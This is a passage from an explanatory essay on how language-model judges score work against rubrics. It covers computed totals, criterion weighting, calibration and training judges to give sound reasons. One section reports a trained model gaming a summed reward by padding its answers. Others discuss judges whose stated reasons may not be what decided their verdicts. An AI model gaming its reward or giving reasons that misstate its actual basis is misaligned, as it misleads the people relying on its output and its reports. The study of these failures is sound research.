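Asking a model to reconsider its own explanation doesn't seem to help much. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain the actions of programs trained to play a survival game. Predictions based on the explanations were right 17% of the time with no check and 18% when the model reflected on its draft. Accuracy rose to 46% when the model split the draft into separate claims, tested doubtful ones by changing the game and rerunning the program, and removed those that failed. Explanations scored at least 0.96 out of 1 for fluency under all three methods,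 so readers could not have used fluency to spot the less reliable ones. The comparison may favor the tested explanations, because the evaluation used the same kind of changes to the game as the tests did.

A similar check could be run on the history essay. If "two long sections are hard to follow" explains the clarity score, shortening those sections should raise it. A model could propose and write the edit, but the test would be whether the judge's score rises. Someone would still have to read the edited essay to make sure that only the length of those sections had changed.

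## Can a scoring system be built so that the shown work is the real work?

Several of the checks above look for a total that doesn't come from the criterion scores. A system can prevent this mismatch by never letting the judge write a total. For the history essay, a program sends the judge three separate requests. The first contains the essay and the definition of accuracy, and the judge returns 8. The other two ask about clarity and completeness, and the judge returns 6 and 9. The program then computes the weighted total, 4.0 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 7.6.

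The last step is faithful by construction, because the sum on the sheet is what produced the total. The judge can't fit its scores to a total either, since the request about completeness contains neither the other two scores nor the number 7.6. The rest of the sheet is less secure:

| What the reader believes | Does the design guarantee it? |
|---|---|
| Each criterion score follows from the essay and the criterion's wording | No. The other criteria can't interfere, but a cue or a general impression still can |
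| The total follows from the criterion scores | Yes |
| The weights are those stated | Yes, as multipliers in the sum |
| The reasons name what moved the score | No |

The program can remove one cue by leaving the author's name out of all three requests, but it can't remove the essay's length or polish. Each request also contains the whole essay, so one general impression can still affect all three scores. When Sunkavalli's judges scored each criterion separately, their halo effect fell by only about half.

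Even with exact multipliers, the criterion with the largest weight may not decide who ranks first. If a class's accuracy scores range from 7 to 9, accuracy can change the totals by at most 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. If clarity scores range from 2 to 10, clarity can change them by up to 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. For this kind of reason, *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), which deals with scores used as training rewards, treats how much to weight a criterion and how to scale its scores before adding them as separate choices.

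### One request per criterion

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents open-source software built on this plan. The software sends each criterion to each judge in a separate request and asks for a verdict with one or two sentences of explanation. A criterion counts as 1 if the work meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and graded levels can fall in between. When a rubric has at least one positive weight, the code adds up the weighted verdicts and divides by the sum of the positive weights, much as in the earlier example with a negative weight. It raises negative totals to 0.

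The judge may also mark a criterion as one it can't assess, and the user chooses beforehand how the code handles such criteria. If the judge couldn't assess the history essay's completeness, skipping that criterion would give 5.8 / 0.8 = 7.25 out of 10, and counting it as zero would give 5.8. A student who doesn't know which rule the code applied can't reproduce the total.

In two tests, roughly one in five or six of the verdicts that go into the sum differed from the human verdict. On 819 pass-or-fail verdicts about students' chemistry answers, Gemini-3-Flash agreed with the human graders 78.0% of the time, or 80.7% with five graded examples in the prompt. *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that build web pages, reports 83.5% agreement across 726 pass-or-fail criteria.

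The chemistry data came without weights, so Rao and Callison-Burch estimated them from the teaching assistants' scores by regression. On three of the four questions, the fit explained at least 98.5% of the variation in scores, and the estimated weights were close to whole numbers. These graders seem to have added up points, unlike the lecturers who thought aloud in the study by Bloxham and colleagues.

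On a set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini-3-Flash matched the reference label 87% of the time on the one pass-or-fail criterion and 38 to 58% of the time on four graded ones. It was within one level on 85 to 93% of the graded verdicts. The difference in match rates is weak evidence that pass-or-fail criteria are easier to judge, because the pass-or-fail criterion was factual accuracy, which may be easier to judge than the others, and a guess is more likely to be right when there are only two options.

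Two judges can apply the same formula to the same work and still disagree widely. In a test on research reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash each scored three systems on 931 weighted criteria. Claude gave OpenAI's system .620, and Gemini gave it .771. Each total follows exactly from the judge's verdicts, so the gap comes from how the two judges interpreted the criteria.

It would be safer if code could score the criteria too, as it can for a word limit, but for many rubrics it can't. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, a language model tried to assign 75 sub-criteria to four kinds of automatic check and found no match for any of them.

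### Locked rubrics and cited evidence

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, add further controls in a system called RULERS. It works in three stages:

1. A language model turns the human rubric into a checklist with rules for evidence. The system then locks the checklist and stores a digital fingerprint of it, so that every essay faces the same one.
2. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence from the text. Where possible, a program checks that the evidence satisfies the rules. Code averages the marks into a score for each trait, such as organization.
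3. A regression fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts the trait scores into a single number, and a second step maps that number onto the human scale.

The evidence check catches invented quotations. It can't show that a quoted passage led to the mark, because the judge returns marks and evidence in the same output and may have picked a passage to suit a mark it had already chosen. All the criteria also share one request, so they can interfere with each other, which separate requests would prevent.

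On one collection of essays, GPT-4o-mini's weighted kappa with human scores was .458 when it scored directly and .708 with RULERS. To see how much of this improvement came from the third stage, Hong and colleagues calibrated the direct scores too, which raised kappa to .541, a third of the improvement. The third stage's real share could be larger, because the regression used several numbers per essay under RULERS and only one under direct scoring.

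They also removed three parts of the system, one at a time, on four datasets. As expected, kappa fell every time, by .02 to .07 without locking, .02 to .05 without evidence, and .04 to .11 without the final mapping. Only one of the twelve drops was clearly larger than the reported uncertainty. The small effect of removing evidence is consistent with judges mostly marking an item the same way whether or not they have to quote something.

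Calibration makes the total harder to explain. The regression uses squares and products of the trait scores, so an extra point for organization can be worth more in one essay than in another. It can also use signals about the judge's uncertainty, which aren't criteria. The last step matches ranks, so an essay whose number is higher than 80% of those in the calibration set gets roughly the human score that was higher than 80% of the human scores. A sheet that showed only the checklist and the final grade would leave all of this out, though calibration may well bring the grade closer to what a teacher would have given.

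### Where the weights come from

A program needs weights to compute a total, and many rubrics don't supply them. *Identified-first evaluation*, described earlier, has someone declare them. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead derives them by asking a language model simpler questions, each about which of two criteria matters more for the task. The model compares each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if it is the same both times.

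Say it ranks accuracy above clarity, and both above completeness. The method records each preference as a fixed ratio, here 2, in a table that compares the row's criterion with the column's:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Clarity** | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Completeness** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The weights are the table's principal eigenvector, the set of weights whose proportions stay the same when multiplied by the table. For three criteria, they can be found by multiplying the numbers in each row, taking the cube root and scaling the results to add up to 1. That gives 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, very close to the weights on the history sheet. If the answers contradict each other too much, for instance by ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, the model compares all the pairs again with its earlier reasons in view.

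The method calculates the weights from the task and the rubric alone, before the judge receives any answer, so they can't have been chosen to favor a particular answer. The weights still come from a model, and a teacher may disagree about what matters.

On six benchmarks, these weights picked the preferred answer 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than equal weights did, using the same criterion verdicts. Asking the model for all the weights at once gained at most 0.8 points and lost accuracy on two benchmarks. The best competing method on each benchmark trailed by only 0.2 to 1.3 points, and Yang and colleagues tuned two settings of their own method separately for each benchmark. Their method also needs many requests, with 90 comparisons for ten criteria and 380 for twenty, and a second round doubles that.

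Weighting criteria by importance seems to help a little, but more elaborate ways of combining scores may not be worth the trouble. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) held the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only the formula. A plain weighted sum chose the better answer 73.2% of the time with one judge and 73.0% with another. Arranging the criteria in a hierarchy, adding a second weighting scheme or doing both gave no consistent gain, with results between 71.3% and 73.3%. The plain sum already used importance weights from 1 to 5, so these results don't contradict the gains over equal weights.

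### When an overall judgment does better

A computed total is easier to check than an overall judgment, but it isn't always the better score. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions with two kinds of reward. In the first, a judge checked each criterion and code added up the weighted results. In the second, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single number from 1 to 10. The model trained on the single number did best overall. Gunjal and colleagues say that fixed weighted sums give more control but may be brittle, and they leave the choice to the user.

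*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how a summed reward can go wrong. The experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions several times, with the same criteria but a different way of turning them into a reward. A language model then scored the answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria that weren't used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

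| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of separate verdicts | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same with a reweighted rubric | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| One verdict per group of criteria, all of which must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |

When a reward sums the points for each criterion, points for easy criteria make up for a missed essential one. Before any training, adding the name of a relevant item to an answer, without discussing it, raised the summed reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. After training on this reward, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

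The history rubric has the same weakness. An essay that scores 2 for accuracy and 10 for both clarity and completeness gets 1.0 + 3.0 + 2.0 = 6.0. The sheet could be entirely faithful, but the grade would still be absurd for a history course. A program could fix this openly, for example by capping the total when accuracy falls below 4. The grouped version in the experiment was less open, because the judge gave one verdict for the whole group and didn't have to show which criterion had failed.

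These results come from a model trained against the score for hundreds of steps, so it had many chances to find easy points. A sum may work well for essays whose authors never saw the rubric. None of the rewards in the table brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level.

Studies of judging have mixed results. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) had four judges decide whether a reference text supported an answer. On one dataset, a single overall verdict was 7 to 16 points more accurate than splitting the answer into claims and checking each, and it used fewer tokens. On another dataset, splitting was 1 to 6 points more accurate. Splitting an answer differs from splitting a rubric, but both assume that small judgments are easier than large ones.

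*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that GPT-4o's agreement with people on one set of essays was .536 with an overall rubric and .167 with separate criteria. The rule for combining the criteria probably explains part of the drop. It was a version of the Pareto rule described earlier, so a single disputed criterion could block a win.

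An overall judgment can be the better grade, but separate scores are more useful for learning what to improve. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) calculates how much one comparison of two answers reveals about their difference on a single criterion. If an overall verdict gives ten criteria equal weight, it provides on the order of 1/10², or a hundredth, of the information that a direct question about that criterion would.

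Putting the reasons first may also have a drawback. Zhang and colleagues trained models with judges that gave a verdict alone, reasons and then a verdict, or a verdict and then reasons. Giving the verdict before the reasons produced the best average result in 12 of 16 settings. The researchers suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can make the verdict that follows it wrong too. If so, reasons that influence the score sometimes make it worse.

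### Exact sums of bad criteria

A formula can't fix criteria that fail to separate good work from bad. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people used rubrics to score outputs at three known levels of quality. Across 30 tasks, their scores ranked the better of two levels higher only 53 to 60% of the time, depending on the levels compared. Ignoring deductions raised the best figures to 63%. Because the graders were people, a more careful model would not necessarily have solved the problem.

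Some bad criteria are easy to catch before anyone uses them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instructs rubric writers to check that a reference answer meets every essential criterion. Any that it fails are wrong or unnecessary. This check wouldn't catch a criterion that every answer meets, good or bad, so it would also make sense to try the rubric on some poor answers.

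### Training judges to give better reasons

Code can guarantee that the scores are added correctly, but not that the reason written beside each score is sound, so developers have tried to train judges to give sound reasons as well as sound verdicts. Ordinary training rewards only the verdict. *Judging the Justification* (2026) points out that two judges that are right equally often earn the same reward, even if one gives good reasons and the other gives nonsense. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) adds that such a reward gives no direct guidance at the points where the judge chooses and weighs its criteria.

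In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measure the problem as *spurious correctness*, the share of correct verdicts whose reasons don't match those in a reference judgment. They found that the closeness of this match predicted the quality of models trained with a judge, beyond what the judge's accuracy predicted. *RightDiff* (2026) reports that when a judge was trained only on verdicts, its accuracy held steady or rose slightly, but it recovered fewer of the reasons people had given, and spurious correctness rose sharply.

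The usual remedy is to multiply two rewards. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) uses

reward = match with human reasons × (1 if the verdict is correct, 0 if not)

The score depends on the order of the judge's reasons as well as their content. Suppose people preferred one essay because the other had a wrong date and omitted two causes of the war. A judge lists the wrong date, then elegant style, then the missing causes. Its first reason matches (1 out of 1), and by the third it has two matches (2 out of 3), so it scores (1 + 0.67)/2 = 0.83. If it had listed elegant style first, it would have scored (0.5 + 0.67)/2 = 0.58. A wrong verdict multiplies either score by zero. *RightDiff* also multiplies its rewards, and its judge recovered the most human reasons and had the lowest spurious correctness of the methods compared.

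*Judging the Justification* scores each rationale without human reasons to compare it with. The score depends on whether the rationale makes sound claims, covers what matters and supports the decision. Even when all the sampled verdicts on a case are right, the method trains the judge to prefer the better-argued ones.

All of these methods reward a judge for giving good reasons, which are not necessarily the ones it used to decide. A judge could learn that people care about wrong dates and mention them every time, while still choosing whichever essay is more polished. Lai and colleagues found a link between matching reasons and later training results, which suggests that such reasons reflect something about how a judge decides, but they may only be a sign of a more capable judge. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026), which trains models that answer questions from documents,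 defines faithfulness as internal consistency and support from the documents. It explicitly doesn't claim that the written reasoning reveals the model's actual computation.

*AdaGuard* (2026) comes closer to testing whether reasoning affects the verdict. It trains a judge that checks texts against safety policies. When the judge chooses to reason at length, it also runs the same case with reasoning turned off and bases part of the reward on whether each verdict was correct. Reasoning that corrects a wrong verdict can therefore earn different credit from reasoning that changes nothing. But the comparison tests the reasoning as a whole, so it wouldn't reveal which sentence affected the verdict, or whether the judge left out the consideration that did. The two verdicts will also sometimes differ by chance, because each comes from a single run.

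The method that secures the total could also secure more of the reasons. The judge would first read the essay and write notes on clarity. A second request would give the judge only the notes and the rubric, and ask for a score. Anything missing from the notes could no longer affect the score. Proof-Before-Preference has a similar rule. But the score would also not reflect any fault the notes left out, and a judge impressed by confident prose could still raise the score by writing admiring notes.
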